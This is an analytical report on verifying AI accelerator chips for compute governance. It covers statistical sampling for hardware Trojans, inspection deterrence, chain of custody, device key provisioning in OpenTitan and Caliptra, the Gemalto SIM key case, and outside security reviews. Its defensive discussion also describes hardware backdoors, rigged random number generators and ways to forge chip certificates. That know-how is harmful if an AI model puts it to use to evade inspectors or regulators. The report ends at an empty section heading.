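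The number of altered chips matters as well as their share of the batch. In *TPAD*, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) compared 50 altered chips in a batch of 100,000 with 5 in a batch of 10,000, both 0.05 per cent. They found that an inspector would have to destroy 8 per cent of the larger batch but 58 per cent of the smaller one for a 99 per cent chance of detection. (The formula gives slightly more, about 9 and 60 per cent.) They conclude that inspectors need non-destructive methods when an attacker alters only a few chips.

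An inspector who knows how an attacker is likely to work can sometimes test fewer chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that uses a separate mask to put a Trojan into a small part of a batch of bank cards, because the money it could steal outweighs the cost of the mask. If such a mask alters every chip on a wafer, the inspector should take one chip from each wafer. At 60 chips per wafer, a batch of 100,000 comes from about 1,670 wafers, so 1,670 perfect inspections would be certain to catch even one altered wafer. Random sampling from the whole batch would require about 4,900 chips for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But sampling by wafer relies on the foundry's record of which chip came from which wafer, and it loses its advantage if the foundry alters only a few chips on each.

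### How many altered chips would matter?

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem and start by asking how much material a cheat would need. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course on the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency treats 75 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so a cheat would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies. For a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy, the inspectors need to check five assemblies.

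The agency's detection target is 90 per cent for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50 per cent for material that would need further processing before use in a weapon, and 20 per cent when inspectors are only checking the seals on such material.

A regulator of AI chips could reason in the same way. Suppose it decides that a cheater would need at least 10,000 unrestricted chips to gain anything important. If they are all in a batch of 100,000 chips, then 29 perfect inspections give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the cheater spreads them among ten million chips, the same chance requires about 3,000 inspections, a tiny share of the total. So sampling can work quite well for a regulator, provided someone keeps a complete register of the chips.

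Sampling works much less well for an owner who fears a backdoor, because one altered chip in the right machine may be enough to steal a secret. An inspector has to destroy 95 per cent of any batch to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single altered chip in it.

### When more chips do not help

If the inspection cannot detect a particular change, d is zero, and P stays at zero for any number of chips. This is easy to overlook when someone reports d as an average. A detection rate of one half could mean that dust and blurred pictures spoil half of all inspections at random, in which case inspecting 600 chips instead of 300 compensates. Or it could mean that the method always detects half of the possible Trojans and never the rest. If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the attacker picks a Trojan at random, inspecting 300 chips then gives about a 48 per cent chance of detection, and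 inspecting more cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

An attacker who knows the inspection method will not choose which cells to swap at random. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cell types that look alike. If two types give identical pictures and the software treats every such cell as genuine, it misses every swap between them. The group's design for a backdoored 28-nanometre processor needed only two such swaps, between inverters and buffers, and no new wiring. An inspector could photograph every copy of that processor without finding anything wrong.

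Running an ordinary program that tries to use privileged resources on one chip would have a better chance of exposing the backdoor than taking another thousand photographs. The backdoor has no trigger, so it is always on, and Dorschel and colleagues accept that such an attempt would reveal it.

Inspections that share a reference or a program can also share mistakes. A function that the designer hid is in every copy of the reference, so comparing chips with the reference won't reveal it, and two laboratories that use the same image-matching software may miss the same changes. Once a sample is large enough to keep sampling error small, an inspector will usually gain more by spending the rest of the budget on a second method, with different software and staff.

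### Can the risk of inspection deter an attack?

An inspector may not need a 95 per cent chance of success if a smaller one is enough to put the attacker off. Suppose the attacker gains R if nobody finds out and loses C if someone does, and the chance of exposure is p. The attack does not pay when

(1 − p)R < pC,

which is the same as p > R / (R + C). If exposure would cost nine times as much as success would bring in, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough. With 1 per cent of the chips altered, that takes 11 inspections instead of 299. With ten altered chips among 100,000, it means destroying roughly 1,050 instead of 26,000.

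Inspections that deter an attack may still be unlikely to stop it. In the example above, an attacker who went ahead anyway would succeed almost nine times out of ten. Deterrence also has to be worth its cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development and finds that it can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less time to catch up, and deterrence takes more monitoring. In one example the agreement can last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on Gan's assumed payoffs, and a regulator cannot easily measure a rival's R and C.

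The calculation assumes that the attacker both collects the reward and pays the penalty. This assumption fails when a state compels a chipmaker to cheat. Suppose the attack is worth $10 billion to the state, and exposure would cost the company $500 billion but the state only $5 billion. A 2 per cent chance of exposure would deter the company if it decided for itself and gained the same reward, but deterring the state would take a 67 per cent chance.

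The attacker also has to believe that inspections will happen. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the usual result for a simple game between an inspector and someone who might break a rule. In the only stable outcome, the inspector sometimes inspects and the other player sometimes cheats. If nobody ever cheated, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and the other player would then benefit from cheating.

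An inspector can do better by making a binding commitment to a random plan. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), such a commitment keeps the other player honest for as long as inspections remain. This is a reason not to end sampling on a known date. If a warehouse worker knows that the laboratory has already taken its samples, they can safely tamper with the remaining chips. The inspector can keep some of the deterrent by reserving the option to recall a few random chips from data centres a year later.

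### Who draws the sample?

All these figures assume a random draw. If a dishonest maker chooses the samples, it will send clean ones, and the size of the sample makes no difference. The NSA also assumes that at least one person with a security clearance is working for the adversary. It suggests having several independent parties pick the chips before shipping and check that the same chips reach the laboratory, or leaving the choice to an automated random process. Petrie and Aarne also want inspectors to scan randomly selected guarantee processors and compare them with a published design.

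Buying some extra chips and having them inspected may be enough for a buyer who only wants to protect its own data. But *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the Flashbots forum, points out that the buyer and maker may be colluding, and that the buyer often has to convince others that its hardware is sound. For example, a regulator that suspects the buyer of evasion can hardly accept a sample that the buyer chose.

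In the protocol that Flashbots later proposed, a random number decides which chips go to which inspectors, so no single party chooses. The seller first lists every chip in a public register under the chip's public key, and inspectors and prospective buyers also register. A public source of randomness then produces the number, which nobody could have predicted. One simple way to select the chips would be to hash this number together with each chip's key and take the chips with the lowest results. Anyone could repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody had interfered with the draw.

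Inspectors publish signed reports of both passes and failures. If an inspector reports a Trojan, the protocol assigns a second inspector to confirm it. Some of the chips that pass go back into the draw for another check, and the rest go to randomly chosen buyers. The protocol can also include planted chips that should fail.

| Step | What it guards against | If inspection destroys the chip |
|---|---|---|
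| Public register | Someone adding or swapping chips after the draw | Still works |
| Random assignment to inspectors | A maker sending bad chips to a friendly inspector | Still works, for a sample |
| Second inspector after a failure | Mistakes and false accusations | Cannot repeat the inspection on the same chip |
| Repeat checks of passed chips | Inspectors who overlook or hide a Trojan | Cannot repeat the inspection on the same chip |
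| Planted bad chips | Inspectors who do not look | Still works, but uses up the planted chips |
| Random assignment to buyers | A maker aiming altered chips at one buyer | Still works, but only with uninspected chips |

Flashbots assumes a non-destructive method that can image a chip with its tamper protection already in place, but no existing method does this well enough to rule out small Trojans. The earlier workshop notes assumed that inspection would destroy the chip, and they state that they did not arrive at a protocol.

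When most chips are clean, an inspector who reports every chip as clean without examining it will nearly always be right, and a repeat check of a clean chip will agree. The organisers therefore plant some chips that should fail. If 5 per cent of the chips are planted, an inspector who passes 50 in a row without looking has a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one of them. The organisers publish a hash of the list of planted chips before the inspections start and reveal the list afterwards, so that nobody can change it in between without being detected.

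The workshop notes leave two disputes open. If an inspector passes a chip that is on the list of planted chips, either the inspector was careless or the maker never altered it. A Trojan reported in a chip that is not on the list may be a real attack or a false accusation. Planted chips also have to contain the kinds of changes a clever attacker would make, because otherwise the test shows only that inspectors can find easy ones.

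If a third of inspectors dishonestly pass every chip, the detection rate d falls by a third, and the sample needed to detect an attack on 1 per cent of the chips grows from 299 to about 450. Flashbots expects an analysis of the protocol to show that, with a given share of honest inspectors and a penalty C, an attack is not worthwhile if the reward is below some amount R. It suggests choosing inspectors from different countries and kinds of organisation, and perhaps requiring a deposit from each. Whistleblowers could also put down a deposit to have a particular chip tested.

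Assigning chips to buyers at random addresses both fears about governance mechanisms, because a maker can't aim a backdoored chip at one customer or reserve chips with a disabled counter for a favoured one. But the protection is weaker in a market with a few huge buyers. If one cloud company takes half the batch, each altered chip has an even chance of going to that company.

### Tying a destroyed chip to its serial number

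A chip proves its identity by signing with its device key, but it cannot sign after an inspector has ground it down. The remaining pictures do not identify which chip was inspected. Unless they can be reliably linked to the chip's entry in the register, an inspector could photograph a clean substitute to protect the maker, or an altered one to harm the maker.

Most of that link has to be in place before the grinding starts. Witnesses from each side could watch the chip sign a fresh random number and check the signature against the public key in the register. They would then record the package's serial number and stay with the chip until the first pictures are ready. For programmable chips, the NSA recommends temporarily loading a PUF into the chip, recording the identity it produces next to the serial number, and then erasing the PUF. Anyone who loads the same PUF later can check that nobody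 has swapped the chip. The agency also wants numbered seals, with their numbers listed on the shipping documents, and a log of everyone who handles a chip or enters the storage area.

The check is weakest between the chip's last signature and its first picture, when someone could substitute another chip. Wu and colleagues describe taking a chip out of its package and polishing its back without destroying it, so an ordinary chip could sign once more at that stage, but not one that erases its keys when someone opens its enclosure. Flashbots notes that blown fuses are relatively large, so if the maker writes a public serial number into fuses, it might be legible in the same pictures as the transistors. That would connect the pictures to a number, although someone could burn the same number into a substitute chip.

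Flashbots also suggests microscopes that sign their pictures. The signatures would make the pictures harder to edit afterwards, but they would not show that the right chip was under the lens, and everyone would have to trust the maker of the microscope.

An inspector who wanted to frame a maker could edit the pictures, alter a genuine chip before examining it, or substitute one made elsewhere. Flashbots thinks it is easier to hold the designer and foundry responsible if nobody else has the layout, but it has not investigated how hard it is to fake a Trojan.

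The best reply to a disputed finding is to examine another chip from the same batch in a different laboratory. If the attack affected the whole run, the second chip will contain the same change, making it very hard to blame the first inspector. If the attacker altered only a few chips, the second will probably be clean, just as it would be if the inspector had faked the evidence. A finding that nobody can reproduce therefore depends almost entirely on custody records and witnesses. The workshop notes suggest doing the analysis in public, much as officials recount disputed votes.

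False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honesty no longer protects a maker completely. If an honest maker has a chance q of being punished anyway, cheating fails to pay only when

(1 − p)R < (p − q)C.

In the earlier example, where the penalty is nine times the reward, a 5 per cent risk of false punishment raises the necessary chance of exposure from 10 to 14.5 per cent. The opposite danger is that a guilty maker claims it was framed and enough people believe the claim to reduce the penalty C, even though the inspector found a real Trojan.

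## How do secret keys get into a chip, and how could outsiders check that nobody kept a copy?

Seals and witnesses can connect a set of photographs to one chip in the register, but the photographs can't show whether anyone has a copy of that chip's device key. A 256-bit key fits on a scrap of paper, and copying it leaves no mark on the chip. A thief may leave the copy unused for years, so a long period without trouble is weak evidence that no copy exists. The auditor therefore has to establish which machine created the key, who could have read it, and when the last opportunity to read it ended.

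### Three origins of a device key

Key injection, in which outside equipment makes the key, is attractive because it is fast. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, a hardware security module (HSM), a protected computer that stores and uses keys without revealing them, can generate high-quality secrets much faster than an OpenTitan chip can. But whoever controls the outside equipment can keep a copy of every key, and Flashbots rejects injection for that reason. They could also put the same key into several chips, and a remote verifier could not tell those chips apart. An HSM reduces these risks, but the maker normally chooses the HSM and writes the software around it.

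The chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise and burn it into its own fuses. If this works, the private key never leaves the chip, so nobody else has a copy. But faulty key-generation code can let outsiders compute private keys from public ones, as the ROCA flaw in Infineon's security chips did. Someone might also read the generator or the fuses through a test port that is still open, or the factory's software might send out a copy of the key. Flashbots suggests a memory that only the random number generator can write to, and only while every other way of reading the generator is switched off.

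Blown fuses may be readable under a microscope, but the device key that Caliptra stores in them is encrypted. Caliptra decrypts it with a second key built into the chip's logic, which CHIPS Alliance describes as shared by a whole class of chips. Anyone who learns this second key from the design files can decrypt the fuse contents of every chip in the class.

With a physical unclonable function (PUF), the chip derives the key from its manufacturing variation each time, so there is no stored key to read. Flashbots explains that a PUF's security depends on three claims: no factory can make two identical PUFs, any attempt to measure one closely enough to learn the secret destroys it, and the variation is unpredictable enough. The raw response differs slightly between readings, so most designs add error correction, and badly designed correction data can reveal part of the secret. Nobody has to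 create or deliver the key, but someone with access to a test port during set-up could record it. A recorded PUF response remains a problem because the chip cannot change its manufacturing variation, whereas a random number generator can produce a new key.

Flashbots prefers to combine a generator with a PUF, so that an attacker needs both secrets. Caliptra instead lets the chip mix its own random number with one supplied by the factory. Suppose the chip contributes a, the factory contributes b, and the key is K = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the two numbers have different bits. A factory that sees a before choosing b can force any key K′ by supplying b = a ⊕ K′. If the chip puts both numbers through a hash function instead, the factory can't force a particular key. But a factory that sees a can still calculate the result, so the chip has to keep its contribution secret.

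### From a locked die to a certified chip

OpenTitan and Caliptra both publish their factory procedures. These are similar because, as Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, point out, Caliptra's life-cycle controller is based on OpenTitan's. This circuit records in fuses how far the chip has progressed, so the chip can move forward but never back. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines these main states:

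| State | What works | What the factory does |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Only the circuit that changes the state | Sends a token, which works like a password, to unlock testing |
| Test unlocked | Processor, debug ports and scan chains | Tests and calibrates the chip; burns in its serial number and later tokens |
| Test locked | The same as in the raw state | Ships the chip to the next factory |
| Production | Processor only | Creates the device key, obtains a certificate and loads the first firmware |
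| Return for repair (RMA) | Everything | Looks for the fault; the chip never goes back into service |

The raw-unlock token is the same for every chip and is built into the gates. It stops a thief who takes untested wafers, but a foundry with the layout could in principle work out the token.

The main protection is the order of the steps. OpenTitan's hardware blocks the root secrets from being loaded while the test ports are open. Before anyone can create a device key, the test machine must send an exit token that puts the chip into the production state and closes the debug ports and scan chains.

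Caliptra has an extra manufacturing state in which the factory creates the device key before the chip enters production. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* is unclear about debug access in this state. According to its text, debug access reopens, but according to its table, only the life-cycle controller and perhaps one chip-level port are accessible without a further unlock. An auditor would need to test which ports work on the actual chip when it receives its key.

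OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes the next steps. The test machine loads a personalisation program, and the chip checks the program's signature against a public key in its permanent boot code. If the chip generates its own secrets, the program takes random numbers from the chip's entropy source, burns them into memory and sets the locks. The chip then derives an identity key pair and sends out the public half. The derivation also uses a secret built into the gates, so a thief with only the fuse contents cannot repeat it.

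The chip sends its public key with an authentication tag, a number that it computes from the message and a secret it shares with the provisioning appliance. The appliance, a server with an HSM on the factory floor, recomputes the tag and, if the two match, signs a certificate for the public key. Without the tag, a worker could substitute a public key from a laptop and receive a valid certificate for a chip that does not exist. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that the first version of Caliptra did not prevent this by itself, and says that version 2.0 protects the integrity of certificate requests.

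In injection, the chip sends a temporary public key, and the appliance uses it to encrypt the new device secrets together with a finished certificate. Both pass through the test machine in encrypted form. But the certificate contains the chip's public identity key, so the appliance must be able to compute the chip's keys before the chip has them.

OpenTitan does not trust either the foundry or the packaging and test contractor to keep secrets, but it assumes that the two will not collude to attack the authentication step, "although some mitigations are considered". The published document does not explain how that step works, but presumably the two companies could combine what they know to compute valid tags and obtain certificates for chips that do not exist. The assumption fits AI chips poorly, because TSMC does much of their packaging and testing as well as making the silicon. A government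 with power over two separate companies could also make them cooperate.

At the end, the appliance sends the certificate to a registry, which also publishes a list of revoked certificates. The code in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* checks that the memory section holding the secrets is locked.

A chip that fails in service may go back to its maker, who needs the debug ports to find the fault. OpenTitan gives each chip its own RMA token for this, which the maker controls. Before the ports open, the hardware erases the owner's data. The life-cycle state is also an input to the key derivation, so a chip in the RMA state produces different keys and cannot sign with its earlier ones. An auditor should still check that the reopened scan chains can't reach the original device key. A maker can also ship the chip in a variant of the production state that rules out RMA, but then can't diagnose it later.

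OpenTitan has no temporary debug mode for working chips. Its designers consider one too dangerous because an outsider could use it to take control without the processor detecting it. Caliptra allows temporary debugging, with up to eight levels of access that each require a signature from the right key, and it includes the chip's security state in its certificates. An owner worried about a backdoor would want to know who holds those keys.

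### One leaked key, or the key that certifies them all

Someone with a copy of one device key can impersonate one chip. This is serious for the chip's owner, whose confidential data may depend on that key. Someone trying to hide 10,000 chips from a regulator would probably need thousands of copied keys, and the regulator might notice if a chip and its impersonator both report in. Once the maker knows that a key has leaked, it can revoke that chip's certificate without affecting any others.

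Anyone with a leaked endorsement key can certify any number of nonexistent chips and report anything they like about location or computation. Waiting for the certificates to expire doesn't help, because both projects give factory certificates an expiry date of 31 December 9999. If the key has also certified 400,000 genuine chips, revoking it invalidates their certificates along with the false ones. A similar problem arose on the web in 2011, when an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued more than 500 false website certificates. Browser makers stopped accepting any of the company's certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

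A maker can limit the damage by using many endorsement keys. With 40 keys, each in a different HSM, one leak would affect about 10,000 chips instead of 400,000. Caliptra reserves space in its fuses for the identity of the HSM used in manufacturing, which would help identify the affected chips. OpenTitan also allows a chip to sign its own certificate, which verifiers then look up in the registry. The maker can then revoke chips individually, and there is no endorsement key to steal, but anyone who can add entries to the registry can register fake chips.

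A chip's maker doesn't have to be the one who certifies its keys. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues describe three arrangements. A company that makes chips for its own use does everything itself. A company that makes them for one large customer can create the device keys and send the certificate requests to the customer, who signs them when the chips arrive. Chips for the open market leave the factory with the maker's certificate. The second arrangement suits a cloud company that doesn't want to rely on its supplier's endorsement key. In a governance scheme, however, it would let the customer certify chips that don't exist, and the customer is the party the regulator is trying to check. The regulator would therefore want to sign the certificates itself or at least countersign them.

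### What happened at Gemalto

The best-known theft of factory keys involved SIM cards, the small chips that identify a phone to its network. Each card contains a secret key, and the phone company needs a copy to recognise the card. The manufacturer therefore burns the key into the card and sends the phone company a file with the keys for the whole shipment.

In February 2015, The Intercept (2015) published documents from Edward Snowden about a joint operation by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, to intercept these files. The agencies searched the emails of people at phone companies and SIM manufacturers for key files in transit. Many companies sent these files by email or ordinary file transfer, with weak encryption or occasionally none. In one two-week trial, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. By June 2010, it had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia. The specific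 counts in the article add up to fewer than 400,000 keys, but the article also gives a three-month total in the millions.

The documents also describe intrusions into Gemalto, then the largest SIM manufacturer. GCHQ wrote on one slide that it believed "we have their entire network". Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) concluded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It had detected two sophisticated attacks in the summer of 2010, but said they had reached only its office networks, where it kept no SIM keys, and could not have led to a massive theft. It also pointed out that it had never sold cards to four of the twelve phone companies in the documents, including the Somali one, and that by GCHQ's own figures only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges came from SIM suppliers.

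Outside experts found the investigation unconvincing. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015), Ronald Prins of the security company Fox IT said that nobody could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment in that time. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that a list of the attacks a company has detected reveals little about those it missed. The cryptographer Matthew Green said Gemalto was wrong to claim that stolen keys would expose only old 2G calls, because no encryption is secure once its keys are stolen.

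The documents are good evidence that the agencies intercepted keys on their way to phone companies. They do not show that anyone copied keys from Gemalto's production systems, though Gemalto's investigation was too brief to rule it out. The slide contains a claim of access but no count of keys taken from inside the company.

Properly encrypting key files seems to have protected them from GCHQ. The agency's automated harvesting failed against Pakistani networks, and its analysts guessed that those networks had begun to transfer keys more securely. Gemalto confirmed that it was using its secure transfer system with Pakistani phone companies at the time.

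A chip that makes its own key pair avoids the problem more completely, because the factory needs to send out only the public key. An eavesdropper gains nothing from a file of public keys, though someone who can change the file could add false ones. Gemalto also said that outside organisations regularly audited and certified its security. An audit of a factory can easily miss a sales office emailing a key file to a customer, so an audit of key provisioning has to cover every place the keys go.

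### Watching and splitting the endorsement key

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which witnesses watch an HSM create an important key. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has used them since 2010 for the key that secures the domain name system, with outside participants and published recordings. For a chip's endorsement key, the witnesses could pick an HSM at random from several new ones, check the hash of its software and watch it generate the key. They could then record the public half and seal the HSM. They would also witness every backup, because each one contains another copy of the key.

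A dishonest maker might supply HSMs that generate predictable keys, which is harder if the HSMs come from suppliers it didn't choose. The maker could also hold an honest ceremony for the root key and later use that key to certify a second endorsement key that no witness knows about. In OpenTitan's procedure, the appliances sign with intermediate keys, using secrets that a cloud service sends them in encrypted form. A ceremony for the root key alone would not cover these later steps, so witnesses also need to approve every intermediate key and check which appliances can use it.

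Splitting the endorsement key removes the need to trust one holder. A simple method hides the secret as the starting point of a line. Suppose the secret is 7, the slope is a random number, here 5, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are then

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11), so f(1) = 1, f(2) = 6 and f(3) = 0.

The holders of the first two shares can subtract to find the slope, 6 − 1 = 5, then go back one step to find the secret, 1 − 5 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the secret, because every value from 0 to 10 is still equally likely. Real schemes use much larger numbers, and they can also let each holder compute part of a signature so the complete key never exists in one place.

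If a maker, a regulator and an independent laboratory each hold a share of the signing key and any two can sign, the maker cannot issue certificates alone. But it can still request a certificate for a key generated on a laptop instead of in a chip. The other holders see only a public key and an authentication tag, and a maker that knows the tag secret can produce both. Splitting the signing key also does not prevent anyone from copying device keys.

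### Checking the program that handles the keys

The personalisation program handles the device secrets before the locks close, so it could leak all of them. Reviewers can read its source code. As with boot code, they can also rebuild the program and compare the result with the one used in the factory. The OpenTitan project publishes such code, which makes this easier.

The chip, however, accepts any program with a valid signature. A dishonest maker could sign a second version that leaks the secrets and use it at night or on one customer's order. The certificate format in *Device Attestation* includes hashes of the permanent boot code and the next stage of firmware, but not of the personalisation program. If the chip added a hash of that program to the message it authenticates for the appliance, the appliance could refuse to certify chips that had run a different one.

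Caliptra avoids part of this problem because its permanent boot code can create the device key. The chipmaker can't swap that code without changing the silicon, so inspectors can compare it with the published version. The code writes the random value for the key to an address that the chipmaker sets in the surrounding circuit, so an auditor has to check that the address leads to the fuses and that nothing else in the chip can read the value on its way there.

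### Counting chips and certificates

An auditor can look for invented chips by comparing the number of certificates with the number of working chips. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Chips printed on 25 wafers | 1,500 |
| Failed the test on the wafer | 450 |
| Broken during packaging | 28 |
| Failed the test after packaging | 15 |
| Chips left to receive a key | 1,007 |
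| Certificates issued | 1,012 |

Five certificates don't match any chip. The cause may be innocent, such as a lost connection that made the factory repeat five requests with new keys. If so, the maker should be able to show the failed attempts in its records and revoke the spare certificates. If the auditor accepted a discrepancy of half a per cent as normal, a maker of a million chips could obtain about 5,000 certificates for chips that don't exist.

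The auditor should also track the 1,007 chips afterwards. Suppose the maker ships 980, inspectors destroy 15 and 12 fail later. The maker must then revoke the certificates of the 27 destroyed or failed chips. The 505 rejected chips should either be available to count or have witnessed records of their destruction.

A dishonest maker could make the totals agree by recording ten dead chips as good and certifying ten keys from a laptop in their place. To catch this, an inspector could connect directly to each finished chip and have it sign a fresh random number. Unlike microscopy, this doesn't destroy the chips, so the inspector can test all of them. The foundry could still make an unrecorded wafer. The totals can also agree even if someone copied all 1,007 device keys, because a copied key needs no extra certificate.

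A public log would let more people check the totals. The maker would publish every certificate in a list that it can add to but not alter, and verifiers would reject any certificate that was not in it. Web browsers already use such logs to expose false website certificates. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole list. With a million certificates, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular one is in the list. Changing an old entry changes the final hash.

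A maker could try to show the regulator one log and its customers another, so everyone has to check that they have the same final hash. It could also openly add entries for chips that don't exist, which would look like any others until somebody asked to see the chips. The log does ensure that nobody can use a stolen endorsement key unnoticed. But it also reveals how many chips the maker produces, which the maker may prefer to keep secret.

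### Testing the random number generator

On-chip generation protects the key only if the chip's random numbers are unpredictable. Thales, which bought Gemalto in 2019, says Caliptra requires the numbers to come from a secure generator whose source of randomness complies with the US standard SP 800-90B. Testers collect large amounts of raw noise, look for patterns and restart the source many times to see whether its output repeats.

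Such tests are much better at finding poor generators than rigged ones. A Trojan could produce its output by encrypting the chip's serial number and a counter with a key that only the attacker knows. The output would pass every statistical test, but the attacker could calculate it exactly. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues designed a change to the doping of an Intel generator that cut the unpredictability of its output from 128 bits to 32, and the output still passed the standard tests. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, so an attacker who could try a million a second, comparing each result with the chip's public key, would find the secret key within 72 minutes.

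Duplicate keys can sometimes reveal a weak generator. If 100,000 chips each used one of those 4.3 billion values at random, there would be about a 69 per cent chance that at least two shared a value, and anyone could search the public log for matching keys. But this search wouldn't work for OpenTitan, which mixes a unique device identifier into its keys, so two chips with the same random root key would still have different public keys. The auditor would have to compare the random values themselves, on sample chips that never go into service.

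Testers need to see the random number generator's noise before the chip processes it, because processing can make even a poor source look random. This requires a test port, which must close before the chip makes its real key. A Trojan could stay inactive while the port is open and tamper with the generator once it closes. Testing the output can't rule this out, so someone also has to check the generator's design and compare the silicon with it.

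### A fresh key after delivery

If someone may have copied the factory's device key, the owner can have the chip make a new one after it arrives. Flashbots notes that this reduces the threat from companies that handled the chip earlier. Caliptra has spare fuses for new random data, which its designers call field entropy. The owner tells the chip to fill these fuses and restart. The chip then derives a new identity key from both the factory secret and the new data, so a thief who has only the factory secret can't work out the new key.

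The process is weakest when the owner registers the new key, because the chip signs that key with its factory key, which the thief may also have. A thief who has the factory key and can intercept the connection could register their own key with certificates that look valid. CHIPS Alliance therefore expects owners to protect this step against remote interference and not to rely on the factory key alone. The owner could disconnect the machine from every network and read the new public key over a short cable. From then on, the owner should accept only that key, even if others are signed with the factory key.

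OpenTitan does something similar whenever a chip is sold. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the chip generates a new random secret for the new owner and derives a new identity from it. It can repeat this with each sale, whereas Caliptra's specification provides only two single-use slots for new data, so the buyer of a used Caliptra chip may find both already full.

A fresh key is more useful to an owner who distrusts the maker than to a regulator who distrusts the owner. An owner who has bought copied factory keys could use them to register a laptop as a chip, and an owner who supplies the new random data would know that part of the secret. The regulator would therefore need an inspector present to confirm that the answer comes from a real chip, and the random data would have to come from the chip or from several parties together.

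The maker can still cheat. It may have rigged the random number generator, which would make the new key as predictable as the old one, or it may sign firmware that leaks the new data. Someone could also read a chip's fuses when it goes back for repair, and CHIPS Alliance says that field entropy does not protect against theft at that stage. Caliptra also has no general service for revoking the new certificates, so the owner or the regulator has to keep a list of accepted keys and remove a chip's key before the chip is sent back.

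## What have outside reviews of security hardware caught, and what have they missed?

Companies that make bank cards, passports and servers already pay outsiders to check their designs, their factories and how they handle keys. The main schemes for chips are Common Criteria, FIPS 140-3 and the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme. Governments have also ordered reviews, including of an American encryption chip and Huawei's telecoms equipment. The record of these reviews is the best available evidence of how well an audit of a governance mechanism would work.

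### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should withstand and the functions meant to counter them. It then pays an approved laboratory to check the product against that document. A national certification body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Inspectors also visit design offices and factories to check who can get in and how staff handle design files and keys. TrustCB (2023), which issues certificates under the Dutch scheme, can certify a site separately, so a maker can reuse one inspection for several products.

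An evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7 describes how deeply the laboratory examines the design and its documents. A separate grade from 1 to 5 describes how capable an attacker the laboratory must imitate. Chips for bank cards and passports normally need the top grade, and the laboratories that evaluate them see the source code. The certification body publishes a report and usually a shortened security target, but the laboratory's detailed findings stay confidential, so a buyer can learn which threats the laboratory considered but not which attacks it tried or how close they came to succeeding.

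FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt or sign data. The maker pays an accredited laboratory, which sees the source code, and a joint US-Canadian programme checks the laboratory's report. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones require protection against physical tampering. Some tests compare the module's output with known correct answers, which shows that it computes correctly but reveals little about what it leaks while computing. The public gets a certificate and the maker's description of the module.

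CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra as "FIPS 140-3 Ready", but a chipmaker that builds Caliptra into a processor would still have to get the resulting module validated to receive a certificate.

### The S.A.F.E. programme

The Open Compute Project, in which large data-centre operators share hardware designs, launched the S.A.F.E. review programme with Microsoft and Google in 2023. Cloud companies had been paying for their own audits of suppliers' firmware, and usually only the company that paid saw the results, according to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, Microsoft, 2023). Under S.A.F.E., the device's maker orders one review that all its customers can use.

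The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) requires the reviewer to start with a threat model, and to write one if the maker doesn't have it. The review then follows one or more of three scopes. Scope 1 covers the source code for boot and firmware. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of the device that should not trust each other, and scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks. A processor might need scope 3 for its root of trust and only scope 2 for its main cores.

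The original S.A.F.E. framework concentrated on firmware. Scopes 2 and 3 now include RTL, and every review must also use AI from January 2027, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a description of services by IOActive, one of the approved reviewers. The programme originally had no list of what a secure device should do. The Open Compute Project added one in January 2026 with a companion framework called S.O.L.I.D., according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

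The maker picks the reviewer from a list approved by a committee. The committee judges applicants mostly by their sample reports, puts new reviewers on probation for a year and can withdraw its approval at any time. A company must not control the firm that audits it, and reviewers must not have ties to firms that sell vulnerabilities.

The maker gets a detailed private report. The public version is a short, signed file that lists the vulnerabilities with severity scores and identifies the firmware by its hash. A verifier can use the hash to check whether a device's attestation report shows the firmware that the reviewer examined.

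Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, stress that nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review and that nothing becomes public unless the maker asks for it. A reviewer who received too little information can refuse to issue the short report. If a device has no report, an outsider can't tell whether the maker never ordered a review or disliked the result. Customers can change this by demanding reports. IOActive notes that since October 2025 Microsoft has required companies that want it to sign their start-up software to get a scope 1 review at least every 12 months. AMD was one of the first companies to try a public short report, for its Instinct MI300X GPUs, so AI hardware has been included from the beginning.

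### What 30 days of work found in Caliptra

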